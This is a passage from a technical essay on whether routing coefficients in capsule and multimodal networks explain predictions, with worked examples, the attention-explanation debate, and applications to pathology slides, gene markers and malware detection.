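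The missing sign causes errors often enough to matter. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the item with the highest weight from each input and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer, as a positive weight would suggest. When they used raw attention weights, the model instead became more confident for 31 per cent of Yelp reviews, 28 per cent of news articles and 40 per cent of questions about images.

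Liu and colleagues then multiplied each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the weight changes, and the failure rates fell to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. In a routing layer, the weight is the coefficient r_ij, and its gradient is p_i (o_j · f_i W_ij), the rate at which the logit changes when everything else is held fixed. Multiplying the two gives the contribution, which is the full term that Tsai and colleagues wrote down but did not plot.

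The sign of the gradient accounts for only part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues kept the sign and discarded the size, the failure rates were 16, 18 and 27 per cent. They also found more failures in networks with more layers. Multimodal Routing has an advantage here because only a linear step lies between the routed features and the logits. That advantage does not extend to the words and sounds, which pass through the encoders first.

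Attention weights also differ from contributions in models that classify microscope slides. A slide can measure 40,000 by 40,000 pixels, so the model cuts it into patches, weights the patches by attention and gives one label to the whole slide, an approach called multiple instance learning. In *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) split a slide's score into one term per patch, which is the attention weight times the product of the patch's vector and the classifier's weights. They conclude that the attention weight alone "is not equivalent to the contribution to the final prediction".

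Their reasoning also shows how attention could mislead a doctor. In a healthy slide, typical healthy patches can get high attention because they support the answer "no tumour". A doctor who reads high attention as a sign of tumour would then mistake healthy tissue for tumour.

*GCE-MIL* (2026) compares the highest-attention patches with a set that its own method learns to select. Removing the high-attention patches changed the score by 0.033, and removing the learned set changed it by 0.176. The learned set kept its advantage when both sets were limited to about 5 per cent of each slide, so the advantage did not come from including more tissue. Some gap is expected because only the learned method is trained to find decisive patches, but the size of the gap suggests that the model's score depended little on the high-attention patches.

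None of these models routes by agreement, so their rates of failure may not apply to models that do. But they show that weights don't always match effects in trained networks, on text as well as images.

### Why one label beat another

When the model chooses one label out of several, its prediction depends only on how far the winning label's logit is above the others. A feature that adds 5 to every logit has no effect, because it leaves these gaps unchanged.

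For example, "positive" could again have the readout vector (0.1, 2), and "negative" could have (0, 4). The text feature sends only 0.08 of its weight to "negative", but the product of its vote and the readout vector for "negative" is 4, so it contributes 0.30. The audio feature contributes nothing to "negative". The logits are 1.90 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative", so the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.83.

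The text feature added 0.18 to "positive" and 0.30 to "negative", so it reduced the lead of "positive" by 0.12. The audio feature increased that lead by 1.72. In its direct effect, the text was weak evidence for "negative", although on a chart of coefficients it would have looked like the main evidence for "positive".

Deleting the text feature shrinks the lead from 1.60 to 1.31, because the audio feature's coefficient falls, and the probability of "positive" drops to 0.79. Deleting the audio feature instead changes the lead to −0.57, and the model outputs "negative". The audio feature was therefore necessary for this prediction, at least when the text was the only other evidence, but the text feature was not.

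With more than two labels, it is usually most informative to compare the predicted label with the runner-up. Emotion recognition makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each emotion, so the logit itself is the right quantity to use, since a positive logit means a probability above one half.

*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) uses sets of handwritten digits to show the benefit of signed scores for each label. Both the attention weights and the paper's signed method identified the 9s in one set as important, but only the signed method showed that they supported class two and counted against class zero.

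### Where a feature goes, or where the evidence came from

So far, each feature's coefficients have summed to 1 across the concepts. Normalising the same scores across the features instead, as attention does, gives different coefficients. The worked example has two features, so equal starting weights are still 0.5 and the scores do not change.

| Feature | Over concepts: "positive" | Over concepts: "negative" | Over features: "positive" | Over features: "negative" |
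|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Audio | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Under the first scheme, each feature's row adds up to 1, and a coefficient is the share of that feature's weight that goes to a given label. Under the second, each label's column adds up to 1, and a coefficient is the share of that label's weight that comes from a given feature. For example, 73 per cent of the weight in "positive" comes from the text feature. Routing normally produces the first kind of coefficient, although people reading a chart of reasons for a prediction usually want the second.

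Even the second kind describes a feature's weight, not its effect. The text feature has a weight of 0.73 but contributes 0.15 to the "positive" logit, about a fifth of the total. The other feature has a weight of 0.27 and contributes 0.56.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues link each direction of normalisation to a different assumption. Normalising over outputs suits a "single parent" assumption, in which each part belongs to one object and the objects compete for parts. Attention normalises over inputs and has a weaker "single child" assumption, in which one input best explains each output and the inputs compete.

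The first assumption makes sense for a nose, which belongs to one face, but much less sense for evidence, since a frown can be a good reason to predict both sadness and anger. The assumption comes from image recognition, and routing from features to labels doesn't need it.

Suppose a hospital model has a single output, the risk of death, and so a single concept. A softmax over one score is always 1, so every feature has a coefficient of 1, whatever the patient's notes or X-ray contain. The contributions still vary and still explain the logit, but the coefficients carry no information. Coefficients that add up to 1 over the features, like those of Hooman and colleagues, would still vary.

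In the other case, a feature supports two labels equally. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "happy", "sad" and "angry" gave "happy" a coefficient of 0.67 earlier. If we add a fourth label, "cheerful", that also scores 2, the coefficient for "happy" drops to 0.40, and "cheerful" gets the same. The clip and the feature's agreement with "happy" are unchanged, but the softmax now splits the weight between two near-synonyms. So one can't compare coefficients between models with different sets of labels.

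Normalising over features instead makes each feature's share depend on the other features. In the worked example, adding a second copy of the text feature would cut the first one's share of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.42 if the scores stayed the same. For slides, Cai and colleagues leave the attention score unnormalised because otherwise a patch's weight would depend on how many other patches the slide contains.

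The direction also determines whether the network can ignore a feature by giving it almost no weight. Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention that does not Explain Away* that ordinary attention puts no lower limit on the total weight an input receives from all the outputs. In a model that answers questions about images, most inputs received almost none. This cannot happen with routing coefficients, because each feature's weights add up to 1. A feature can still have little influence on the prediction if its activation is near 0 or its products with the readout vectors are tiny.

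Ding and colleagues propose normalising the weights twice, first over the outputs for each input and then over the inputs for each output. Every input then keeps a total weight of at least 1 divided by the number of inputs, or 0.01 for a hundred inputs.

Slot attention takes the same two steps. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* to divide a scene into objects. A fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for the parts of an image through a softmax over the slots. The network then divides each weight by its slot's total, which gives each slot a weighted average of the parts. Unlike the concepts in a routing model, a slot has no label and can represent any object. *When Slots Compete* (2026) still uses the softmax over slots and describes the method as learned clustering.

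The two steps produce two sets of weights in the same network, and a chart could show either. In the worked example, the coefficients of 0.92 and 0.82 for "positive" become 0.53 and 0.47 after the second step. A caption therefore has to give the direction of normalisation and the step at which the program saved the numbers. The quickest check is to add up the saved numbers along each direction and see which totals are 1.

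### When the logit is not a plain sum

Splitting the logit into contributions is exact only if nothing non-linear happens between the weighted sum and the score. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to a slide's prediction because of non-linear steps in the network. It cites Additive MIL, which allows the prediction to be split exactly into contributions from regions of the slide, as one of only two slide classifiers its authors know of that are interpretable by design.

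In some routing models, the logit is also not a plain sum of weighted votes. In *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, Tsai and colleagues add up the weighted votes for each upper capsule and then apply layer normalisation, which helped their routing converge. This shifts the numbers in the vector to an average of 0 and scales them to a standard spread. One can still split the logit by treating the spread measured for that input as a fixed divisor and applying the same shift and scaling to each weighted vote. The resulting terms add up to the logit, apart from any constant. But the divisor depends on all the features, so these terms are an even poorer guide to what would happen if one feature changed.

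Slot attention also passes each average through a small recurrent network, so its weights don't give an exact split into one term per input. Deletion is the safer method there.

### What to report for one prediction

For a model like Multimodal Routing, a usable account of one prediction takes five steps:

1. Save the activations, the coefficients from the last round, the votes and the readout vectors.
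2. Compute every feature's contribution to the predicted label and to the runner-up, and check that the contributions add up to the two logits. If the code adds a constant to each logit, list it separately, since it belongs to no feature.
3. Subtract the runner-up's contributions from those of the predicted label.
4. Set each activation to 0 in turn, run the routing again, and record the new probability and whether the label changes.
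5. Compare each contribution with its average over the dataset.

Samek and colleagues consider a feature relevant only if it differs from a reference value and the output is sensitive to the feature. The contributions here use zero as their reference. If the audio feature adds about 1.7 to the lead of "positive" in every clip, it helps explain the size of the logit but not why this clip came out differently from others. If its average contribution were 0.2, the same 1.7 would help much more to explain that difference.

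For the worked example with both readout vectors, (0.1, 2) and (0, 4), the result could read as follows:

"The model chose 'positive' with a probability of 0.83. The audio feature added 1.72 to the lead of 'positive' over 'negative', and the text feature subtracted 0.12. Without the audio feature, the model would have chosen 'negative'. It would still have chosen 'positive' without the text feature, with a probability of 0.79. The text feature sent 92 per cent of its weight to 'positive', and the audio feature sent 82 per cent."

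Each verb in this statement matches one kind of number. A feature "sends" weight when the number is a coefficient normalised over concepts, and it "adds" to a lead when the number is a contribution. "Would have chosen" applies only to deletion, and only after someone has run the model again. None of the three numbers supports a sentence such as "the text was 92 per cent responsible". Tsai and colleagues chart the product of activation and coefficient, and Hooman and colleagues call the same product in their model the effective contribution. Both uses need a modest caption too, perhaps "weight sent to the label".

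It is reasonable to say that the model made a prediction "because of" a feature when the feature's contribution and deletion effect are both large and point the same way, as they do for the audio here. When they conflict, as they do for the text, it is more helpful to give both numbers and explain briefly that the text slightly favoured "negative" directly but also increased the audio's weight for "positive".

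The sentence should also keep the word "feature", because the audio feature is a list of numbers that an encoder computed from the whole recording. We can't tell from a contribution of 1.72 whether the model picked up a cheerful tone, the speed of the speech or the hiss of a particular microphone.

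## Tracing a coefficient back to words, pixels or genes

The vote, the routing coefficient and the contribution are all computed from the vector f_i = E_i(x), where x is the clip and E_i is the encoder for feature i, usually a network with many layers. They don't show how the encoder computed that vector. If two encoders computed the same vector from different sounds, the routing layer would produce the same numbers for both.

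If routing coefficients show that a hospital model relied heavily on its X-ray feature, a doctor still doesn't know whether the encoder responded to a shadow on the lung or to a mark that one ward's machine prints in the corner of every picture. Finding out requires explaining the encoder as well, and that explanation can have its own errors.

### Did the model use the combination?

With a combined feature, even the stream is uncertain, since a high coefficient for the text-and-face feature may reflect the words alone.

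In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) present a test of whether a model uses information that its inputs convey only in combination. They call a model additive if its score is the sum of one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image. In an additive model, a smile in the image adds the same amount to the score whatever the text says. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), finds the additive scores closest to a trained model's scores and checks whether the predictions stay the same.

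The method pairs every text in a sample with every image, including pairs that never occurred together, and runs the model on all of them. For each real example it then computes:

projected score = average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − average over all pairs

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores have a smaller total squared error over these pairs. (One equation in their paper adds the overall average, but their algorithm and worked example correctly subtract it.)

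Suppose a sample has only two clips. In one, a woman tells a cheerful story and smiles. In the other, a man tells a sad story and frowns. Swapping the faces gives four pairs, and three models assign them these logits for "happy":

| Model | Cheerful story, smile | Cheerful story, frown | Sad story, smile | Sad story, frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

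All three give the woman's clip a logit of 3. In model B, the cheerful story averages 1, the smile averages 1 and all four pairs average 0, so the projected logit is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The missing 1 comes from the combination. The same averages split the woman's logit in each model:

| Model | Overall average | Story | Face | Combination | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
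| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The coefficient from the text-and-face feature to "happy" could be 0.8 in all three models, even though model A doesn't use the combination and model C uses only the combination.

Hessel and Lee first tried the projection on tasks that require both inputs. On artificial data whose label depends on how two vectors relate to each other, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing. On questions about pictures, it reduced the accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent.

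They then tested seven tasks based on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. In six of them, the projection barely lowered the score. On one Twitter sentiment task, a model able to use combinations of text and image scored 80.9 per cent, and a linear, additive one scored 76.1. The better model still scored 80.7 after the projection removed those combinations, so nearly all its advantage came from making better use of the text and the image separately.

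These models date from 2020, so the results are only weak evidence of how often newer ones use combinations. But they are a good reason to doubt Tsai and colleagues' reading of the *Sweeney Todd* clip. Tsai and colleagues took a high value for the text-and-face feature to mean that the model had used the words and the face in combination.

Routing complicates the test because it makes the streams interact even if no encoder combines them. In the worked example with separate text and audio features, removing the text also lowered the audio's coefficient. Projecting the final logit would count this interaction as a combination of text and audio. To test the text-and-face feature itself, one can instead project its vector and activation, put the additive versions back into the network and run the routing again. If the logits barely change, the prediction hardly depended on information that the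 words and face convey only together.

The mismatched pairs are the main weakness. Tsai and colleagues aligned the face measurements with the words, so anyone swapping faces between clips would have to stretch or trim the measurements, and the model may behave oddly on the mismatched pairs. The number of runs also grows with the square of the sample size. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of, for example, 500 examples, which still requires 250,000 runs.

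The test can be applied to single examples, with caution. The projection lowered performance on only one social-media task, which asks how a tweet's text and image relate. It changed 14.5 per cent of the predicted labels on that task, and when either the original or the projected label was right, the original was right only 55 per cent of the time. A changed label therefore shows that the model combined text and image for that tweet, but not that combining them helped.

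### From cell types to genes

Biologists use routing coefficients to look for marker genes, whose activity is characteristic of one cell type. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and a capsule network can learn to recognise cell types from these measurements. Researchers then trace the network's coefficients back to individual genes. If the coefficients don't reflect how the network made its prediction, a laboratory could end up studying the wrong gene.

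Wang, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *scCapsNet-mask*, describe how their earlier model, scCapsNet, makes this connection, and then simplify it. The encoder for each feature, which they call a primary capsule, is a single layer of weights followed by a simple non-linear function. The search for genes has three steps:

1. Average the coefficients over all cells of one type and find the capsule with a high coefficient for that type.
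2. Take the capsule's weight matrix, which has one column per gene, and order the genes by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the columns differ most.
3. Move along one of these directions in slices, tracking how well the network recognises each cell type, and cut off the list where accuracy for the chosen type collapses.

Among 15 types of mouse retinal cells, accuracy for the chosen type fell close to 0 at the cut, while accuracy for the other types changed little. This is useful evidence because it concerns the network's output. However, the method places the cut where accuracy falls, so the fall can't confirm that choice. The stable accuracy for the other types is more convincing, since removing genes at random would probably have harmed several types at once.

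The selected genes include 15 known markers, such as *Prkca*. This is encouraging, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how long the gene lists are, because a long enough list will contain some markers by chance.

In the original scCapsNet, the first step required inspecting the results by hand, because one cell type could depend on several capsules and one capsule could contribute to several types. The newer version gives each cell type its own capsule and blocks all other connections. This makes the genes easier to find, but the coefficients no longer help to identify the capsule, because the designers have already assigned one to each type.

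The resulting list also describes a cell type rather than an individual cell. The weight matrix is the same for every cell, so a gene can rank high even if it is not expressed in the cell being studied. For a single cell, it would be better to multiply each gene's column in the matrix by the gene's expression in that cell, which gives the gene's exact contribution to the capsule's vector before the non-linear step.

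*MultiCapsNet* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this tracing by giving every capsule a named set of inputs. One of its models checks possible mutations in tumour DNA. It divides 71 properties of each case into eight groups, such as the type of cancer and the human reviewer who labeled the case, and each group feeds one capsule. The paper uses the average coefficient from a capsule to a label as the importance of that capsule's group. The reviewer group, for example, contributed to the label "ambiguous", perhaps because some reviewers used that label more readily than others.

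To check these scores, they shuffled each property, measured how much the performance of a different neural network fell, and added up the falls within each group. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.876, but this rests on only eight points, and both methods gave the tumour's variant reads very high importance. One group far above the rest can produce such a correlation almost on its own. Two networks can also rely on different inputs, so the agreement is better evidence of which data are informative than of what MultiCapsNet used. Shuffling the groups in MultiCapsNet itself would have been a more direct test.

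Another version has 696 capsules. Half of them each receive genes controlled by a single transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, and the other half each receive genes from a single network of interacting proteins. Many of the top capsules fit earlier research. For example, *Gata1* and *Gata2* ranked high for dendritic cells, immune cells whose development involves both.

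The capsule's name can mislead, though, because a high coefficient for the *Gata1* capsule concerns the genes that *Gata1* controls. When Wang and colleagues removed each transcription factor's own activity from its capsule in a third dataset, about 90 per cent of the 30 top-ranked factors for each cell type stayed the same, so the rankings depended little on that activity.

In that dataset they also compared their results with SCENIC, an established method for finding transcription factors, and reported many matches. Some agreement was likely from the start, because they had used SCENIC's 253 groups of genes to build the capsules, so both methods were choosing from the same list.

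### One gene at a time

In *RareCapsNet*, Ray and Lall (2026) trace coefficients to genes by experiment. Their network is designed to detect rare cell types, some of which make up less than 1 per cent of a sample. It has 32 primary capsules, and its encoder has one more layer than scCapsNet's, so the weights of a single layer no longer connect genes to capsules.

For each cell type, Ray and Lall choose the capsule with the largest average coefficient. They take a training cell, set every gene except one to zero, run the network and record the coefficient from that capsule to the cell type. They repeat this for every gene and every training cell, then average the coefficients for each gene. With 2,000 genes and 10,000 cells, this would take 20 million runs.

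Ray and Lall choose genes with unusually high averages as markers. They fit a normal distribution to the averages and calculate how unlikely each gene's average would be under that distribution. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5 per cent. If only one of 2,000 genes qualifies, its average has to be about four standard deviations above the mean.

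The procedure finds plausible genes. For plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare immune type, the top genes include *CLEC4C* and *LILRA4*, and for megakaryocytes, which produce platelets, they include *PF4* and *PPBP*. Ray and Lall confirmed these in public databases of marker genes and found that the listed genes tend to have functions that suit the cell type, such as platelet activation. They rightly call genes without such support only "putative".

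These checks show that the method can recover known biology. But a gene that is very active in one cell type and silent elsewhere would stand out in almost any analysis, even a simple comparison of averages. Finding the known markers therefore doesn't establish whether the network used these genes in the way the coefficients suggest.

A more serious concern is that the masked inputs are unlike any in the network's training data. Ray and Lall kept only cells with more than 1,000 active genes, but a masked input has at most one active gene. Their main results include no test of how the network behaves on such inputs.

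Coefficients measured with a single active gene may reveal little about that gene. The squashing function in a capsule network shrinks short vectors sharply, so a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. With only one gene active, the capsules may be so short that their votes produce agreement scores near zero, which leaves the coefficients close to an even split (0.077 each for 13 cell types). This does not happen if the network's learned constants activate the capsules by themselves, but then much of the coefficient does not depend on the gene.

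If a cell doesn't express the chosen gene, masking the other genes leaves an input of all zeros, which always gives the same baseline coefficient. A gene's average coefficient therefore depends on both how strongly it affects the routing and how many cells express it.

The choice of cells to average over then matters, and the paper gives two versions. Its equation averages over all cell types with equal weight, while its written algorithm averages only over cells of the type in question. Suppose the baseline is 0.08 and there are 13 types. A true marker, active in 90 per cent of the cells of its own type and in no other cells, raises the coefficient to 0.58. A common gene, active in every cell, raises it only to 0.13.

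| Averaging | True marker | Common gene |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of the type only (algorithm) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| All 13 types equally (equation) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Under the equation, the common gene wins. Anyone reusing the method should check which version the code runs.

Ray and Lall prove that the procedure controls false discoveries, but the proof assumes that the calculated probabilities are correct for genes that aren't markers. If the averages of ordinary genes have a long upper tail, the procedure will label some of them as markers. Even if the assumption holds, the 5 per cent limit on false discoveries applies to genes with unusual coefficients in this network, which don't necessarily distinguish the cells in nature.

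One-gene inputs also can't reveal genes that matter only together, for the same reason that a smile alone can't show how model C above works. The opposite experiment is to silence a few genes and leave the rest of the cell intact. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *scCaT*, do something close to this in a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous overreaction to infection. They suppress some of the gene inputs and record which capsules change. Such inputs stay closer to real cells, although a gene's effect can be hidden when others carry the same information. (Their capsules feed a further transformer and don't stand for diagnoses, so their coefficients couldn't explain a diagnosis directly.)

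It would be sensible to run both experiments and record the predicted cell type as well as the coefficient. If *CLEC4C* alone raises the coefficient but the network still predicts the wrong cell type, the gene influences the routing but isn't enough for a correct prediction.

### Combining the two levels

If the encoder has weights of its own, one can follow the largest weights from the routing coefficients back to the input. *iCapsNets* (Wang, Hu and Ji, 2020) does this for text. Its encoder turns each short run of words into a vector, and each primary capsule is an attention-weighted average of these vectors. To explain a label, the method selects the capsules with the largest routing coefficients for that label, then the runs of words with the largest attention weights in each capsule. With two capsules and two three-word runs from each, the explanation for a news article is at most 12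 words long.

Wang and colleagues apply the method to articles and online questions and conclude that the highlighted words justify the predictions well, even the wrong ones. One article about Olympic swimmers has the official label "world", but the model predicted "sports", which most readers would also find reasonable. Examples like these only test whether an explanation looks plausible. Wang and colleagues don't delete the highlighted words to see whether the predicted label changes.

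The method also leaves out the vectors at both levels. A run of words can have a large attention weight but a vector that hardly affects the label, just as a feature can have a large coefficient but a small contribution. The method could have included the vectors, because every step from the word vectors to the class capsule is a weighted sum until the final squashing. For fixed weights, one could calculate exactly how much each run of words adds to the class capsule's vector before squashing, apart from the network's learned constants.

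*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. Its detector represents a program as a graph whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are possible jumps between them. Six experts summarise the graph in different ways. For each program, a gate picks two of them and gives them weights that add up to 1. The final logits are the weighted sum of those two experts' logits.

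To find the edges that mattered, they explain each chosen expert separately with Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from a neutral starting point to its actual value and adds up the effect of each part on the output. They then combine the scores:

score of edge m = Σ_e α_e β_em

Here α_e is the gate's weight for expert e, and β_em is the score of edge m within that expert. An edge therefore ranks high if it scores high within an expert with a large weight.

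When the weights are constant, the Integrated Gradients scores for a weighted sum are the weighted sum of its scores for the individual terms. So if the gate's weights stayed fixed, the formula would give exactly the scores for the whole model.

But the gate's weights depend on the program too. Suppose the two experts give "malware" logits of 4 and 1 and the gate weights them equally, for a total of 2.5. Removing one edge leaves both experts' logits unchanged but shifts the gate's weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The total falls to 1.6, yet the edge gets a score of 0 because it affects only the gate's weights.

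The experts' scores must also be in the same units. Shokouhinejad and colleagues optionally rescale each expert's scores to a common range, which makes charts easier to compare. But if the most important edge changes the logit by 3 in one expert and by 0.1 in another, rescaling can make the two edges look equally important. The combined scores then no longer sum to any quantity in the model.

The version that uses two of the six experts, with a training term that encourages balanced use of all six, was 93.6 per cent accurate, compared with 92.3 per cent for a version that averages all six. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 156 programs, which would make the difference two programs.

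That version also had the best explanations by two measures: how often the prediction changes when the highest-scoring edges are removed, and how often it stays the same when only those edges remain. Shokouhinejad and colleagues conclude that explanations are more faithful when they take the gate into account. However, they compared five separately trained detectors, and some may be easier to explain than others. Testing the formula would require explaining the same detector twice, once with the gate's weights and once with equal weights.

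The formula can be adapted to Multimodal Routing. For label j, the score of a word or a moment of sound m is:

score of m = Σ_i p_i r_ij a_im

Here a_im is the part of the product of readout vector and vote that Integrated Gradients assigns to m within encoder i. Multiplying the coefficient by an importance score that leaves out this product would lose the sign again. With the product included, the scores divide the contributions among the words and sounds, relative to the neutral input.

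This calculation holds the activations and coefficients fixed, although they also depend on the clip. One can instead apply Integrated Gradients to the entire network, from the clip to the logit, and let both vary. This needs no coefficients and is the better choice for someone who only wants to know which words mattered. The version with fixed coefficients can also show which features a word acted through, for example that "love" acted mostly through the text feature and hardly through the text-and-face feature. If the two versions give different results for a word, the difference is the part of its influence that came from changing the activations and the routing.

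## What the dispute over attention weights implies for routing

Researchers had much the same argument earlier about attention weights. By 2019, they commonly highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a model's output. Several studies then tested this practice, mostly on text classifiers. Their tests work on a routing layer with only small changes, but not all of their results transfer.

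### Do large weights mark the important inputs?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word and rerunning the model.

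Their main models read each text with a BiLSTM, a network that goes through the words in both directions, so the vector it computes for one word can contain information about all the others. An attention layer then averages these vectors. For comparison, they trained models with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by each other measure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the average tau. For the three classification tasks, it shows the averages for one of the two classes, and those for the other class differ by less than 0.1.

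| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts on baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about importance. They concede that the order of many irrelevant words adds noise to tau, but the same noise should have affected the simple encoder, which did much better.

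Part of that improvement follows from the algebra. With a simple encoder, a word affects the output only through its own vector, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out is a fairer comparison because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion. The simple encoder's correlations were higher there too, by about 0.375 on average, probably because the BiLSTM spreads information between words. The BiLSTM's attention weights apply to vectors that mix information from the whole text, but a chart attaches each weight to a single word.

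In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test of the weights by applying it to the mixed vectors themselves. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In models that attend to sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label more often than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed it.

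They then removed vectors in order of attention weight until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. They also ranked the vectors by gradient, this time the rate at which the model's confidence changes with each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Some models kept their label until a large share of several hundred word vectors had been removed.

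In models without an encoder, far fewer removals were enough to change the label, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports the same explanation. It describes LSTM models trained to make their word vectors more different from one another. Removing vectors in order of attention changed the label much sooner in these models than in ordinary LSTMs.

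This objection also applies to routing, since routed features come from encoders that mix their inputs too. In Multimodal Routing, each feature's encoder mixes only that feature's own streams, but the transcript feeds four of the seven features, so removing the top-ranked feature may well leave the predicted labels unchanged here too.

The tau values from text models are weak evidence of how large the problem is for routing. Seven features form only 21 pairs, so the tau for a single clip would have to be at least 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It is simpler to count, over many clips, how often the feature with the largest coefficient also has the largest deletion effect.

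### Can other weights give the same answer?

Jain and Wallace's other experiment caused more controversy. They kept a trained model's word vectors but replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the output stayed at 0.01, a negative prediction. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

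Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as two sets of weights can be. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably determined those predictions, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

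*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that a chart attributing a prediction to "waste" is misleading if a chart attributing it to "was" goes with the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained component computes the weights and that the rest of the model learned to work with it. Weights that someone sets by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any model. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction also doesn't show that the model didn't use the first. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and a two-class model reduces each review to a single score, so it's unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

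In their view, the argument needs a complete rival model, so they trained some. Each rival had to match the original's outputs on all texts while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one rival reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693. Rivals therefore exist, but they matched the original's outputs less closely than the text-by-text search had suggested they could. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method produced rivals for classification but failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

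Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed learned attention. With equal weights for every word, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. They dropped the news tasks from their analysis, since weights that a model hardly needs can't explain much. They then retrained each model from eight random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights no longer looked unusual.

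Finally, they used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

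The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself did, while the rival's weights hurt its performance on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures real information about which words matter.

That seems right as a claim about the task but is weaker as a claim about the model. The IMDb rival in this table had an F1 score of 0.905 with weights that gave the simple network only 0.700. A BiLSTM can evidently perform well without good weights, presumably because its word vectors already contain what it needs. So the original weights may correctly identify the important words even if the original model's answers hardly depended on those weights.

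*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses a related concern in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and the model's training must have covered the altered states they create. By that standard, weights set by hand are poor evidence unless the model was trained to handle them.

Replacing coefficients by hand proves even less about routing than replacing weights does about attention. An attention layer computes its weights with parameters that are separate from the vectors it averages, so it could learn different weights for the same vectors. In Multimodal Routing, the votes' agreement with the concepts determines the coefficients, which then multiply the same votes. Changing a coefficient from 0.92 to 0.10 while keeping the votes therefore usually produces a state that the routing loop could not have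 reached.

But a complete rival is still possible. Each vote in Multimodal Routing has 64 numbers, but only its component along the readout vector adds directly to the logit. The rest of the vote still affects the agreement with the concept, and therefore the coefficient. Suppose the readout vector for "positive" is (0, 1), so that only the second number of each vote counts. All activations are 1, and all votes for "negative" are zero. One round of routing from equal coefficients gives the following results for two networks.

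| Network | Feature | Vote for "positive" | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text | (2, 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A | Audio | (0, 0.74) | 0.61 | 0.45 |
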